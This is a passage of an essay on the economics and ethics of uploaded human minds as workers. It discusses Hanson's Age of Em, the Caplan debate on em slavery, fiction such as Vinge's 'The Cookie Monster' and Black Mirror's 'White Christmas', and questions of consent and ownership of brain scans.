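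Hanson compares the winning clans to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, but they would earn little more than their upkeep because every rival would be just as good. The formula also implies nearly equal pay across trades, because a plumber's brain needs about the same hardware as an accountant's and training costs almost nothing per copy.

Employers often copy whole teams. In trades that need large numbers of similar workers, the members of a team start together, socialise mostly with each other, and end or retire together. They work perhaps 12 hours each subjective day. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, which is close to six 12-hour days.

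According to *The Age of Em*, the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, so an hour of an em's thinking costs about the same whether it takes an hour on the clock or 3.6 seconds. To ems running at 1,000 times human speed, a signal that crosses 15 kilometres seems to take a twentieth of a second, and Hanson reckons that ems farther apart than that could not meet comfortably in virtual reality. This is one reason he puts them in a few dense, hot cities.

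Running fast also protects an em's career. Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month. A worker at human speed would have to keep up with twelve doublings a year, while one running a thousand times faster would experience about 83 years between doublings. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Klein (2016) reports Hanson's guess that an em would have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, which would take just over five weeks at a thousand times human speed. By then its mind would have become too inflexible to compete, and it would retire to a slower speed.

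Caplan calls the monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He would be amazed if ems doubled today's growth rate, because of zoning rules, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks. If he is right, wages would take longer to fall, because the computers needed to run more ems would take longer to build, and ems would have less need to run fast. But slower growth would not remove the incentive to make another copy as long as it earned more than it cost.

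Careers would begin differently too. For example, a firm that needs bridge inspectors might train a hundred copies of John in a hundred different ways, then copy the best one 50,000 times. Hanson notes that employers want a lot of variation among trainees but very little among workers. The other ninety-nine Johns would have spent years learning a trade in which nobody needs them. The successful John can at least see what to expect by looking at how life has gone for older copies of him in the same job.

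The first ems would be adults at the peak of their careers, in occupations with many customers. Hanson gives Fitch the examples of software engineers and lawyers, and says there isn't much demand for chief executives. Employers would soon want younger minds that could adapt to the new world. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so he imagines em firms asking parents for permission to scan promising young children. He acknowledges that this has great potential for ethical conflict.

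### What a spur saves

Spurs do most of the work in Hanson's economy. A spur is a copy that an em makes of itself for one short task, often at the start of the working day. It ends or retires when the task is done. Many tasks would take about an hour of subjective time. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

A spur costs less per hour of work than an ordinary em because nobody has to pay for its rest. Suppose hardware costs $1 per subjective hour. An ordinary em who works 12 hours a day, six days a week, needs 168 hours of computing to do 72 hours of work, so each hour of work costs $2.33. A spur starts the morning rested because it is copied from a rested parent, and it stops before it needs sleep or a day off, so each hour of its work costs $1.

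The employer loses whatever the spur learned. When one of Caplan's readers suggested switching off an em chef as soon as it had produced a recipe, Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. At the invented prices, a spur is the better choice if an hour's experience is worth less than $1.33. A lawyer can safely give a spur her hundredth standard lease, but she should meet a new client herself, especially if she expects to make a thousand lasting copies later, because all of them will remember the meeting.

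Forgetting can also be useful. An engineer might want to sell an invention without revealing how it works. She and the buyer each make a spur, and the two spurs go into what Hanson calls a safe, a sealed program that lets out a single bit of information. The engineer's spur explains the invention to the buyer's spur, which answers yes or no. Both spurs then end, and the buyer learns only whether he would have agreed to buy after hearing the explanation.

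Operators in "Lena" also replace their workers when they tire, but they lie to MMAcevedo about where he is. A spur, by contrast, remembers deciding that morning to make a spur. Hanson expects ems to see a spur's end as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, though whether it amounts to death is a separate question. He also expects competition to favour this attitude, because an em who couldn't bear to make spurs would charge at least twice as much for the same routine work.

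### Would slavery pay?

Hanson doesn't rule out em slavery, but he argues that it would earn owners little. A slave owner gains the difference between what the slave produces and what she costs to keep. In an invented example, a free em lawyer earns $21,000 a year and her computer costs $20,000. An owner could take at most $1,000 a year, and would have to pay for guards and monitoring out of that. A reader of Hanson's blog added that even a slight preference for free labour among customers would make slavery unprofitable. If the owner in this example had to charge 5% less, he would lose $1,050 a year per lawyer, which is more than the whole gain.

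At the top of Hanson's range, however, the lawyer's work is worth $80,000, and an owner who pays only for her hardware keeps $60,000 of it. Other owners would make slaves of their own until the gap between the value of the work and the hardware cost closed, but the first ones would profit greatly in the meantime. Even a $1,000 gap would yield $500 million a year from half a million lawyers.

Slavery brings little profit because a free em has so little left to take, but that isn't much consolation for the workers. An enslaved em might live in the same virtual flat on nearly the same income, but she could no longer quit, refuse to be copied or stop her owner from hurting her. The ems in Hanson's scenario worry about this a good deal. In 1994, Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could secretly run millions more and torture them until they worked.

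### Caplan's objection and Hanson's reply

Caplan (2016) argues that most ems would in effect be slaves. He thinks most people would not regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what kind of life the copies would have, and self-interest would lead them to choose docile people and use threats.

Slave owners in the past didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill 90% of his workforce. Copying solves this. In Caplan's proposal, the owner makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death reasons to excel, and records what they achieve. He then demands the same from every other copy, under threat of torture. If the trial shows that the lawyer can draft forty contracts a day, the owner knows that a copy who drafts thirty is holding back.

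Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious. If he is right, they would not suffer, and biological humans would be rich. But if ems are conscious, he expects their lives to be "hard, if not hellish", as he wrote on Econlib.

Hanson first replied that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work. His ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and he doubted that torturing them would get more out of them in the long run. Caplan answered that research on motivation studies workers who are free to quit, and who would soon do so if an employer used pain on them. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, feared execution, and built a bomb quickly. This example supports Caplan less well than he thinks, because the Soviet team worked from an American design that spies had stolen, and the state rewarded the leading scientists lavishly.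 It is therefore hard to tell how much of their speed came from fear.

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery* summarises his reading on the history of slavery. Owners used the harshest control for work such as mining, rowing and picking cotton. Domestic slaves and those with complex jobs had more discretion and sometimes their own income, which a few used to buy their freedom. Other owners let slaves find their own work and collected a debt or a share of their earnings. Fenoaltea's *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (online 2009) offers an economic model along similar lines. It compares the use of pain and supervision with ordinary rewards, both in work that demands effort and in work that demands care.

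Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, which was far too low. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) corrects this to at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. He also disputes Hanson's suggestion that poor credit markets might explain why American owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors, since those markets were well developed and helped people buy slaves. The corrections weaken Hanson's claim that slaves were usually a minority and show that slavery could dominate a whole economy for generations, but they don't affect his point about complex jobs.

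Hanson explained that point in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss who can watch each rower in a galley can whip the lazy ones. If he can see only the speed of the ship, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he learns only how long the voyage took, the result depends so much on wind and weather that a man's effort barely changes his chance of a beating, and even terrible punishments stop working. Hanson thinks most modern jobs are like the last case. From Caplan's trial, the owner could learn what a lawyer can do in general, but not whether a particular client needed an unusual clause. A resentful lawyer could leave it out without anyone noticing for years.

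Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, argued that ems would run so fast that a human owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for years of their time, like sailors on the longest voyages of earlier centuries. The owner could appoint ems as overseers, but they might well sympathise with the workers.

Hanson's own account of spurs weakens this reply. If most work consists of hour-long tasks, an owner can give the same task to ten identical copies and compare the results, which removes much of the noise. Sabotage is also harder to plan in an hour. Caplan's methods would therefore suit the routine work that makes up most of the em economy, while Hanson's argument applies to managers, designers and others with long memories and wide discretion.

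However, an owner of spurs may have little need to use pain, because he can look for a copy who enjoys the task and make every spur from her.

Caplan goes further and expects owners to copy the most "robot-like" people they can find, humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan judged 80% of the material wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calculated 63% from Caplan's own marks and attributed half of their disagreements to Caplan's assumption that workers would be robot-like. Hanson had found no research suggesting that robot-like workers or tortured slaves were the most productive in modern jobs. Caplan cited none either, so the question remains open, but a firm that wanted a persuasive negotiator would have good reason not to copy someone submissive.

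### Would it be a good life?

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist. They would be poor, but they would not go hungry, fall ill or live in dirt. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, could expect a comfortable retirement, and would usually have a right to suicide. Most humans before the last few centuries also lived near subsistence, usually with far more pain. Caplan finds this a strange reassurance, because no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear that their child was destined for the same wage as almost every animal that ever lived.

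Another reason Hanson expects contentment is that people choose whether to copy themselves. The lawyer in his 1994 example makes a copy only if she thinks its life will be worth living. As wages fall, people who need more than work and a small flat stop making copies, while those who value life even when it is hard continue. After many rounds of copying, nearly everyone alive descends from somebody who thought this life was a good one.

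But selection can raise reported satisfaction by changing who does the work, without improving the life that comes with it. Suppose that one person in a million would be happy to review contracts for 12 hours a day with little else to live for. If she makes a million copies of herself and everybody else quits, satisfaction in the trade rises from one in a million to 100%, although the job hasn't changed. She would report the same satisfaction whether she had a rare gift for finding meaning in contracts or had learned to expect very little because of what she had gone without.

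Fitch raised a related worry when he compared the selection of ems to domestication, in which breeders may prefer duller and more passive animals. He found some reassurance in Hanson's expectation that ems would have varied and even risky childhoods, and that only the most successful would be copied. That eases the worry about dullness, but ems would still be selected for success at work.

In fairness to Hanson, people don't usually overrule a neighbour who sincerely says her life is good, even if they would hate it themselves. A nun or a long-distance lorry driver might reasonably resent being told that her happiness doesn't count because the job attracts people like her. But an employer who picks workers for their contentment has a financial interest in whether they say their lives are good. Hanson also considers the possibility that investors might use drugs or torture to shape an upload's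 values, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. He doesn't advocate this and suspects that natural variety would make it unnecessary, but he thinks someone would probably try it if it worked.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap with Sandberg, considers a worse outcome in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his "multipolar" scenario, many powers compete after advanced machine minds arrive, and none is strong enough to make rules for the rest. Wages fall to subsistence, much as they do in Hanson's account. Bostrom asks whether the most efficient work would be any fun, since workers who could do without music, jokes and idle conversation would save time and have an advantage. Firms might then replace parts of a mind with standard modules that did the same job more efficiently, until what remained was highly intelligent but had no experiences.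 He describes the result as "a Disneyland without children", a society full of marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

The blogger Scott Alexander has a similar fear. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* quotes his prediction that technology will bring new chances to "throw values under the bus for increased competitiveness". Hanson regards this as an exaggerated terror of competition, and under his assumptions ems have some protection. Engineers can make only small changes to a mind they don't understand, so an employer who wants the lawyer's skill has to take her sense of humour with it. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested removing self-awareness and keeping the intellect, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this. But in his 1994 essay he expects the age of uploads to end when somebody learns to make large changes to a mind, and he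 declines to predict what happens after that.

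## How do other stories make uploaded minds work?

Hanson's ems work because their pay covers their upkeep and because they descend from people who thought that was a good deal. Most uploaded workers in fiction never agreed to work, so their owners need other ways to make them do it. The operators in "Lena" rely on lies and fresh copies. In other stories, owners use short lifespans, solitary confinement, or debt, or they cut out the parts of a person that might object.

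### Starting the day again

In Vernor Vinge's novella "The Cookie Monster" (2003), a professor named Gerry Reich secretly scans Dixie Mae Leigh when she comes in for a job test, then runs her uploaded mind on his computer. The upload believes she has just started answering customers' emails at LotsaTech, an enormous technology company, in an office that looks out over Los Angeles. She has sat through six days of classes. Her best job before this was flipping burgers, and she is determined to make a career of this one. Reich restarts the whole team at the end of her first working day, and Dixie Mae starts the job again with the same enthusiasm.

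Reich runs other teams in other buildings on the same simulated hillside. The characters guess that they live about a thousand times faster than he does, which would give this timetable:

| Team | Length of one run | Time on Reich's clock | What they believe | Contact with outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam graders | 1 day | about 1½ minutes | a day of very well-paid marking | phone calls, mostly to voicemail |
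| Customer support | 1 week | 10 minutes | the first week of a real career | none until the week is over |
| Surveillance analysts | 3 months | just over 2 hours | a secret summer project | none |
| Hardware researchers | 1 year | under 9 hours | a last chance to finish a doctorate | "monthly" messages to Reich |

The longer a team runs, the more Reich has to isolate it, because its members have more time to notice that something is wrong. He can let the graders use the phone. One of them, a student named Ellen Garcia, has a pleasant chat with a friend about his party on Saturday, then learns that he took Reich's test too, so she was probably talking to another upload.

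Ordinary ambition keeps these people working. Reich uses personality tests to pick articulate, motivated candidates, then gives them jobs they will do brilliantly for as long as the run lasts. Victor, a cynical colleague, tells Dixie Mae that LotsaTech has hired the wrong staff. He says some are too educated to stay, others are too clever, and her temper will soon get her sacked. These problems would matter to most employers, but Reich only needs the staff to last until five o'clock.

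Research is harder to run this way. Rob Lusk, a graduate student, designs the quantum computers that run all the other uploads, and each year's work has to build on the last. Reich resets Lusk but gives the next Lusk his predecessor's results, disguised as other people's data. Lusk and his partner, Danny Eastland, hide a message to their future selves in one of those files. They call it a cookie, after the small file a website leaves on a visitor's computer to recognise them next time.

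The next Lusk needs a key to read the file, and Reich would soon spot a key in Lusk's own data. So the two men put it in the header of an insulting email to Dixie Mae, full of childhood secrets that an earlier Dixie Mae had told them. She storms across the campus to find the culprit, and two copies of Ellen join her on the way. She delivers the key to Lusk, who thinks it is his first day, and he learns from the file that this is the 1,237th run of his life.

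Reich can't close the escape route without losing the research he needs, because anything that carries results from one run to the next can also carry a warning. The conspirators also rely on each new Dixie Mae being as easy to enrage as the last, just as Reich relies on her being as eager.

They haven't won by the end, though. Dixie Mae goes back to her building for the reset, and in most of her runs she never learns the truth. Reich's latest list of goals for Lusk includes a technique that might let Reich alter memories and remove the conflicting dates that gave him away. Lusk has to make credible progress on it, or Reich will notice the drop in his output.

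Reich can't read his workers' minds, so he watches what they produce and occasionally uploads a spy. He keeps one spy, Victor, loyal by promising that he will rejoin his own body at the end of the day with all his memories. Victor believes this, but Ellen knows the theory and tells him it is impossible, because the difficulty of merging memories into a living brain grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Victor has presumably been through many resets too.

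### The hacker who wants to be erased

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the stored hacker McCoy Pauley loses his memory whenever somebody unplugs him. Pauley, nicknamed the Dixie Flatline because he once survived brain death, has since died of a heart defect, but a cassette holds a recording of his skills and personality. Case, a younger hacker who learned from him in Miami, connects the cassette to a computer and talks to it. When Case disconnects the cassette and connects it again, the voice asks who he is.

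The recording is in read-only memory (ROM), which a computer can read but not change. The study guide LitCharts takes this to mean that Pauley's personality can no longer develop. Case needs a partner who can remember the job from one hour to the next, so he gives the recording, which the novel calls a construct, some working memory on another machine. When he then tells it that it is a ROM construct and asks whether it is willing to take part in a break-in, it replies, "You gonna tell me I got a choice, boy?"

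With memory, the construct has time to think about its situation. *Immortal ROMs* (Coane, 2006) quotes at length a passage in which it tells Case that it has worked out that it is dead. It says it is bothered that nothing bothers it. It tells a story about a man in a Siberian camp whose frostbitten thumb was cut off by medics. A month later, the man lay awake because his thumb itched. Pauley told him to scratch it, but the itch was in the missing thumb. The construct then asks Case to erase it when the job is over.

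Coane wonders whether Pauley's emotions failed to survive the copying. The construct's own complaint suggests that, but it still has at least one firm preference, which is to be deleted as payment for the job. According to LitCharts' *chapter 17*, it later stops Wintermute, the artificial intelligence behind the job, to make sure this will happen. An employer can't threaten the construct with deletion, since that is its fee, and it has no future for anyone to improve. Paying it also means losing the best hacker on file, so a less honourable employer would have good reason to break the promise and unplug it until the next job, when it wouldn't remember the promise.

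His fate is unclear. A second artificial intelligence tells Case that Pauley "has his wish" and more, and the construct vanishes. On the last page, Case is working alone when he hears "the laugh that wasn't laughter" close by. LitCharts' *chapter 24* attributes it to Pauley. This fits Gibson's earlier description of the construct's laugh as a stab of cold down Case's spine. If the laugh is his, Pauley still exists, with more freedom than before, although he had asked to end.

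Taciuch's *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues* contrasts Pauley with Linda Lee, Case's murdered girlfriend, whom the second intelligence keeps on a simulated beach. Pauley is essentially a recording, which would make him far easier for an employer to manage than Linda. She runs in memory that can change, and even the intelligence that keeps her there doesn't know her thoughts and can't stop her from running into the sea.

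### Copies that hope to get home

In David Brin's novel *Kiln People* (2002), people routinely merge a copy's memories back into their own, which Ellen says is impossible. They press a copy of their minds into a clay body, called a ditto, and send it out to work. Dittos aren't software, so they aren't strictly uploads, but managing them poses the same problem. A ditto has all of its original's memories up to the moment of copying and falls apart after about a day. If it gets home in time, the original can load its memories, which Brin calls inloading.

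The ditto knows all of this, because it remembers making itself that morning. It works in the hope of being remembered. Brin's hero is a private detective called Albert Morris, and the novel opens with one of his dittos fleeing attackers along the bottom of a river, desperate to get home before it dissolves. It cares less about the work than about the chance that its day will become part of Morris's life.

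The arrangement gives the original many extra days of experience. If Morris sent out three dittos a day and took back all their memories, he would remember four days for every day his body aged. Hanson's spurs, by contrast, usually end without returning any memories.

The weakness is that the original decides which days are worth keeping. A ditto that solves a murder can expect Morris to load its memories, but he has little reason to load an afternoon of cleaning toilets. One of his cheap green dittos, made for chores, decides on the first day of the story that it would rather go to the beach. People in the novel call a copy like this a frankie, after Frankenstein. It has no obvious defect. It has Morris's intelligence and has noticed that it will live for only a day and gains nothing by spending that day on errands.

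The law does little to protect dittos, because injuring one is an offence against its owner's property. Thieves also kidnap dittos and make pirate copies of them, much as Hanson feared in 1994. A stolen copy loses its only reward, because it will never get home.

### Six months with nothing to do

Charlie Brooker's "White Christmas" (2014), a special episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, shows how to get work from a copy that refuses. Greta, a wealthy woman, pays for a digital copy of herself, called a cookie, to run her house. The copy already knows how she likes her toast. It wakes up believing that it is Greta and that something has gone wrong with her operation. Matt, a technician, explains what it is, gives it a simulated body and puts it in an empty white room with a control panel.

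Greta's copy refuses to work. Matt changes its speed so that it lives through three weeks in a few moments of his time, with nothing to see, read or do, and no way to sleep. When it still refuses, he gives it six months. It comes out begging for something to do, and from then on it opens the blinds, warms the floor and makes the toast for the real Greta when she wakes up.

Matt tells the copy everything, so he has no lie to maintain, and he never touches it. Punishing it with six months of solitary confinement costs about $4,400 at the invented price of $1 per subjective hour, however fast the copy runs, and Matt doesn't have to wait for it to end. A prison would have to feed and guard a human in isolation for the whole six months.

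The method can fail if the technician leaves a copy alone for too long. Matt says such copies become too disturbed to be useful and end up as cannon fodder in computer games. But he could presumably restart a copy from its snapshot and try a shorter period, just as operators in "Lena" restart theirs and try different dates. Threats also suit the job because it is routine and Greta can see at once whether the toast is right.

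Another copy in the episode, Joe, doesn't know he is a copy. He believes he has shared a remote cabin with Matt for years, and he finally talks about two deaths. The cabin is a simulation that the police are using to get his confession. Once they have it, an officer sets the copy to experience a thousand years a minute over Christmas, with the same pop song playing. One day at that rate would be 1.44 million years of experience and would cost about $12.6 billion at the invented price. An officer could do this on a whim only if computing were almost free, and then cost would no longer deter anyone from such cruelty.

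### Owners and debts

Hannu Rajaniemi's novel *The Quantum Thief* (2010) is set in a solar system where owning minds has long been normal and uploads are called gogols. The name recalls Nikolai Gogol's novel *Dead Souls*, in which a swindler buys dead serfs who are still listed as alive on the tax rolls so that he can borrow money against them. The Sobornost, a powerful collective of uploads, uses vast numbers of gogols, including as the minds of weapons. Pirates steal the minds of living people to make new gogols. Early in the book, a young detective investigates the death of a chocolatier whose mind they have taken.

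The Sobornost's founders fill much of it with copies of themselves. A copy tends to share its original's aims, so the founders have less need for force. They treat everyone else more harshly. The thief of the title, Jean le Flambeur, begins the novel in the Dilemma Prison, where copies of the inmates play the prisoner's dilemma with guns. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Le Flambeur is shot, wakes and plays again. Unlike Dixie Mae, he remembers the earlier rounds, because his jailers want him to learn from them. A warrior called Mieli breaks him out, but only because her patron wants him to steal something.

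The Martian city in the novel has a milder system. Its citizens carry a limited stock of time, which they also spend as money. When a citizen's time runs out, the body dies and the mind goes into one of the machines that maintain and defend the city. After a term of service, the citizen gets a human body back. People dislike the prospect, but everyone has to serve, and they expect the service to end.

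In the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* (2009), such a term is a debt. Hostile machines have ruined the Earth, and millions of refugees escaped only as transmitted minds. Because there are far more minds than bodies, corporations offer the refugees work, often as software or in cheap mechanical bodies, and promise them a better body at the end of the contract. The workers know what they are and have signed an agreement, but they may face indefinite storage if they refuse.

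At Hanson's wages, a worker might never pay off such a contract. Suppose she earns $21,000 a year, pays $20,000 for her hardware, and owes her employer $50,000 for a body. She can repay $1,000 a year, so the debt takes fifty years to clear without interest. At 2% interest, the first year's charge is also $1,000, so the debt never shrinks, even if the employer doesn't threaten her or lie about the date. Some workers in the game escape to the outer solar system, where anarchist settlements reject indenture, but an upload can leave only if somebody there will give it a computer to run on.

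In "The Gods Will Not Be Chained" (2014), by the American writer Ken Liu, an ordinary technology company owns the uploaded mind. A schoolgirl called Maddie starts receiving emoji messages from her dead father, an engineer. His employer scanned him as he was dying and kept the part of him that designs chips, without telling his family that the scan worked. The company wanted his expertise without his attachments, but as he does more of the work, more of his former self returns, and he looks for his daughter.

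*Pantheon* (2022), an animated series based on Liu's stories, adds an engineer called Vinod Chanda. A rival firm abducts him, scans him alive and against his will, and sets him to work in a simulated office. He discovers what has happened, breaks out and turns on the company. Both firms put skilled engineers inside the kind of system that skilled engineers know how to attack.

### Part of a person

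Liu's company fails to keep a skill separate from the man who had it. By contrast, no one in Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010), set mostly in Iran in the late 2020s, can upload a whole person. Nasim, a computer scientist at a virtual-reality company, instead uses a technique called side-loading. A volunteer lies in a scanner and reacts to pictures, words or scenes, and software adjusts a general model of a human brain until the model reacts the same way. She first copies a footballer's way of playing, so that fans can join a match with him.

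Other firms see that a model like this could do service work. It might have a shop assistant's tact and understanding of speech without her memories of home or any wish to go there. In theory, this is the most complete form of control in any of these stories, because a worker with no idea of life outside the job has nothing to ask for. Its owner doesn't need to lie to it or punish it.

Nobody can tell how much of a person is copied along with the skill. Saboteurs who object to the trade attack Nasim's company, and one of them finally tells her what they want, saying, "If you want to make it human, make it whole." He argues that she should either build a machine that is plainly not a person or give it everything a person has, including the right to refuse. Nasim can't easily answer him, because her models are useful to the extent that they share human abilities, and she doesn't know which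 of those abilities come with feelings.

Egan tries the method for a much more sympathetic purpose. Martin, a widowed journalist with terminal cancer, asks Nasim to make a partial copy of him to help raise his young son in virtual reality. He trains it for months. In a trial it loses its temper with a simulated version of the boy, and Martin abandons the plan. He might have been just as angry himself, but he could have reconsidered and apologised, and the copy may lack whatever would have made him do so.

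### What the worker remembers

| Work | Means of control | What the worker knows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Cookie Monster" | resets | at first, nothing | workers pass messages between runs but are still captive |
| *Neuromancer* | storage without memory | that he is a recording, once somebody tells him | he asks for erasure and may not get it |
| *Kiln People* | a one-day life, with hope of returning | everything | most go home, but one deserts |
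| "White Christmas" | months of empty time | everything, in Greta's case | the copy obeys |
| *The Quantum Thief* | ownership, selection and punishment | varies | the thief escapes into another job |
| *Eclipse Phase* | debt for a body | the terms of the contract | some finish, some escape |
| Liu's stories and *Pantheon* | company ownership and missing memories | little at first | the engineers recover themselves and break out |
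| *Zendegi* | copying only part of a person | perhaps nothing | saboteurs attack the trade |

These stories treat memory very differently. Reich erases it to keep his workers fresh. Brin's dittos work in the hope that their memories will be kept, which is their reward. Greta's copy has to remember the white room for the punishment to work. Case gives Pauley memory because the job requires it, and this lets Pauley realise that he is dead.

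In several of the stories, owners lose control because they want difficult work done. Reich must pass on Lusk's results, and Chanda's employer needs an engineer who can think for himself. Greta only wants her copy to make toast, and the copy never finds a way to resist. This fits Hanson's view that coercion suits simple jobs better than complex ones, but it is weak evidence, because novelists need something to go wrong and a worker clever enough to rebel makes a better hero.

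The stories differ more on how people would treat copies of themselves. Hanson's lawyer asks whether a copy's life would be worth living before she makes one. Greta could ask the same question, but she buys a copy of herself as a household appliance. Morris gives his dittos dull and dangerous jobs, but he has some reason to care how their days go, because he will remember those days as his own if he loads their memories. Greta doesn't have that reason, because she will never remember her copy's time in the white room.

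## Can an uploaded worker consent to the work?

Greta agreed to have herself copied. Her copy at first refused to work, but later begged for work. A company selling such copies could cite Greta's signature or the copy's begging without mentioning that the copy had first refused.

Three kinds of agreement bear on whether an uploaded worker has consented. The original can agree before the scan, and a copy can agree when it wakes. A copy can also agree after somebody has edited it, worn it down, or picked it from many others because it was willing.

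### What the original can promise

Suppose a hospital pays a surgeon $50,000 to have her brain scanned, and the contract says that her copy will perform surgery for a year without pay. The scan doesn't harm her, and she goes home with the money. The copy remembers reading and signing the contract, and the copy's first shift starts in an hour.

The copy accurately remembers agreeing to the work, but that memory can't oblige her to do it. If engineers inserted the same memory into a stranger, the stranger wouldn't owe the hospital a year of surgery. Adults can take on burdens for themselves but not usually for other adults. Once the copy wakes, she and the surgeon have separate lives, and she has to do the work while the surgeon keeps the fee.

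If the copy is a new person, the surgeon's position is closer to a parent's. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, discusses a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Kavka thinks they act wrongly even if life as a slave is better for the child than never existing, and Bales agrees. The parents' willingness makes no difference, since the child is the one who will be enslaved.

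The hospital's best answer is that a copy inherits promises along with memories. The copy will want to keep practising under the surgeon's licence, and she will say that she trained for ten years. If she can claim the licence and the training, she can't easily disown the contract. This answer is most convincing when the scan destroys the brain, because then only one person is left who could keep the promise, the surgeon expected to wake up as that person, and the $50,000 is in the copy's account.

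But an inherited promise gives the hospital less than it wants. If it starts forty copies, it is unclear whether each owes a full year, which would give the hospital forty years of surgery for one signature, or whether they share the year and owe about nine days each. A lawyer could specify that every copy owes a year, however many there are, but then the surgeon would be promising an unlimited number of years of work, and it is doubtful that anybody could grasp what that meant. Courts also rarely force people to do personal work they have promised. They order compensation instead, so the copy would inherit a debt but could still refuse to work.

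Consent can also go out of date. The philosopher John Stuart Mill generally trusted people to judge their own interests, but in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he made an exception for anyone who tries to decide irrevocably what will suit them in the distant future. Acevedo approved copies of himself for years and later wanted every one deleted. An instance started in 2075 still has his enthusiasm from 2031 and doesn't know he changed his mind.

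### Who owns the scan?

The hospital might say it needs no promise from anyone, because it owns the file. The closest real precedent is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a Supreme Court of California case about a doctor who made a commercial product from his patient's cells.

In October 1976, David Golde, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended removing the spleen of John Moore, a patient with a rare leukaemia. Moore signed a consent form. He later sued, alleging that Golde had arranged before the operation to take parts of the spleen for research. The court had not yet tried the facts, so it had to assume that Moore's account was true. For seven years after the operation, Moore travelled from Seattle to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm because Golde told him that his health required it. Golde grew a line of living cells from Moore's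 white blood cells, and the university patented it in 1984. A company agreed to pay at least $330,000 over three years and gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares. When Moore asked whether his tissue had commercial value, the researchers told him it had none.

The court allowed Moore to sue Golde for hiding these interests when asking for consent, but not for conversion, the legal wrong of interfering with somebody's property. It reasoned that no earlier court had treated research on human cells as conversion, that California law left patients little control over tissue after its removal, and that the patented line was a product of the researchers' skill. The judges also worried that, because conversion doesn't require fault, Moore could have sued every scientist who received a sample, including those who didn't know he objected. They left open whether removed cells could be property for some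 other purpose.

An operator of uploads would like this ruling, because a snapshot also leaves the body, takes great skill to turn into something useful, and passes through many hands. The fictional courts in "Lena" reach a similar result. But two of the reasons for the real ruling count against the operator.

Moore had compared his cells to a name or a face, which businesses may not use without permission. The court rejected the comparison because the researchers wanted the cells to make lymphokines, immune-system chemicals that have the same structure in everybody. But a hospital wants the surgeon's snapshot for what sets her apart from other surgeons. The snapshot captures far more of what sets her apart than a photograph of her face does, so the cases about names and faces fit it better than Moore's case does.

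The court's concern for innocent researchers doesn't carry over well either, because an operator who starts a snapshot can ask whether it objects, while a scientist can't ask cells in a dish whether the donor minds. The snapshot may also object before the operator asks. He can remain innocently unaware of an objection only if he never listens, or if he lies to the instance so that it has nothing to object to.

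Winning ownership of their snapshots would not have helped the originals' copies much. Acevedo could have stopped the pirates, but his copies would still have had an owner. The problem for Greta's copy is that Greta controls it.

The part of the case that Moore won is more useful. It would require a clinic that scanned patients for medical reasons, while planning to rent out their copies, to tell them about the plan first. However, the Supreme Court of California placed this duty on the doctor and held that the university and the companies could be liable only through him, so somebody who bought the snapshot three sales later might owe the original nothing. If the hospital holds a copy to the surgeon's promises, the copy should also inherit the surgeon's complaints, including any complaint that the clinic lied to her.

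### Asking the copy

A copy's own agreement on waking looks much better, because she is the one who will do the work. She would need to know what the work involves and be able to refuse it safely, but operators have reasons to deny her both.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) follows an imaginary emulation, Emma, as a company makes her safe and useful enough to sell. It identifies ten ways the company may wrong her, including deception. The company wants to know what Emma would do if she escaped, so it makes her believe she has. If she behaves badly, engineers erase the memory, adjust her and try again. The engineers also find that she does office work best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

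Emma couldn't give informed consent to these tests at the time, because telling her about them would spoil them. But she could agree in advance to some deception, as a shop assistant can agree to visits from inspectors posing as customers. That would cover an occasional staged escape, but not lies about the year or whether she is an upload, because those facts would affect whether she wanted the job. Bradley and Saad add that her consent would have to last. If engineers keep changing her, she may no longer agree to what she accepted last month.

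Refusing is harder still, because the person asking also controls the computer the upload runs on. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) uses the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs in order to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as a matter of degree, so a person is less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit when the other person can withhold it.

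An upload on one company's computer does badly on all three counts: she needs power to go on thinking, one operator supplies it, and without legal protection he can cut it off whenever he likes. He can also change her mood or copy her without her noticing. Small children depend on adults almost as completely, but they grow out of it, and an airline passenger chooses to depend on the pilot. Chomanski points out that nobody can ask an emulation before creating it whether it accepts this dependence.

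An uploaded worker may be sincere when she agrees to a job. But if the operator might switch her off for refusing, he can't tell whether she wants the job or only wants to go on existing, and she may not know either.

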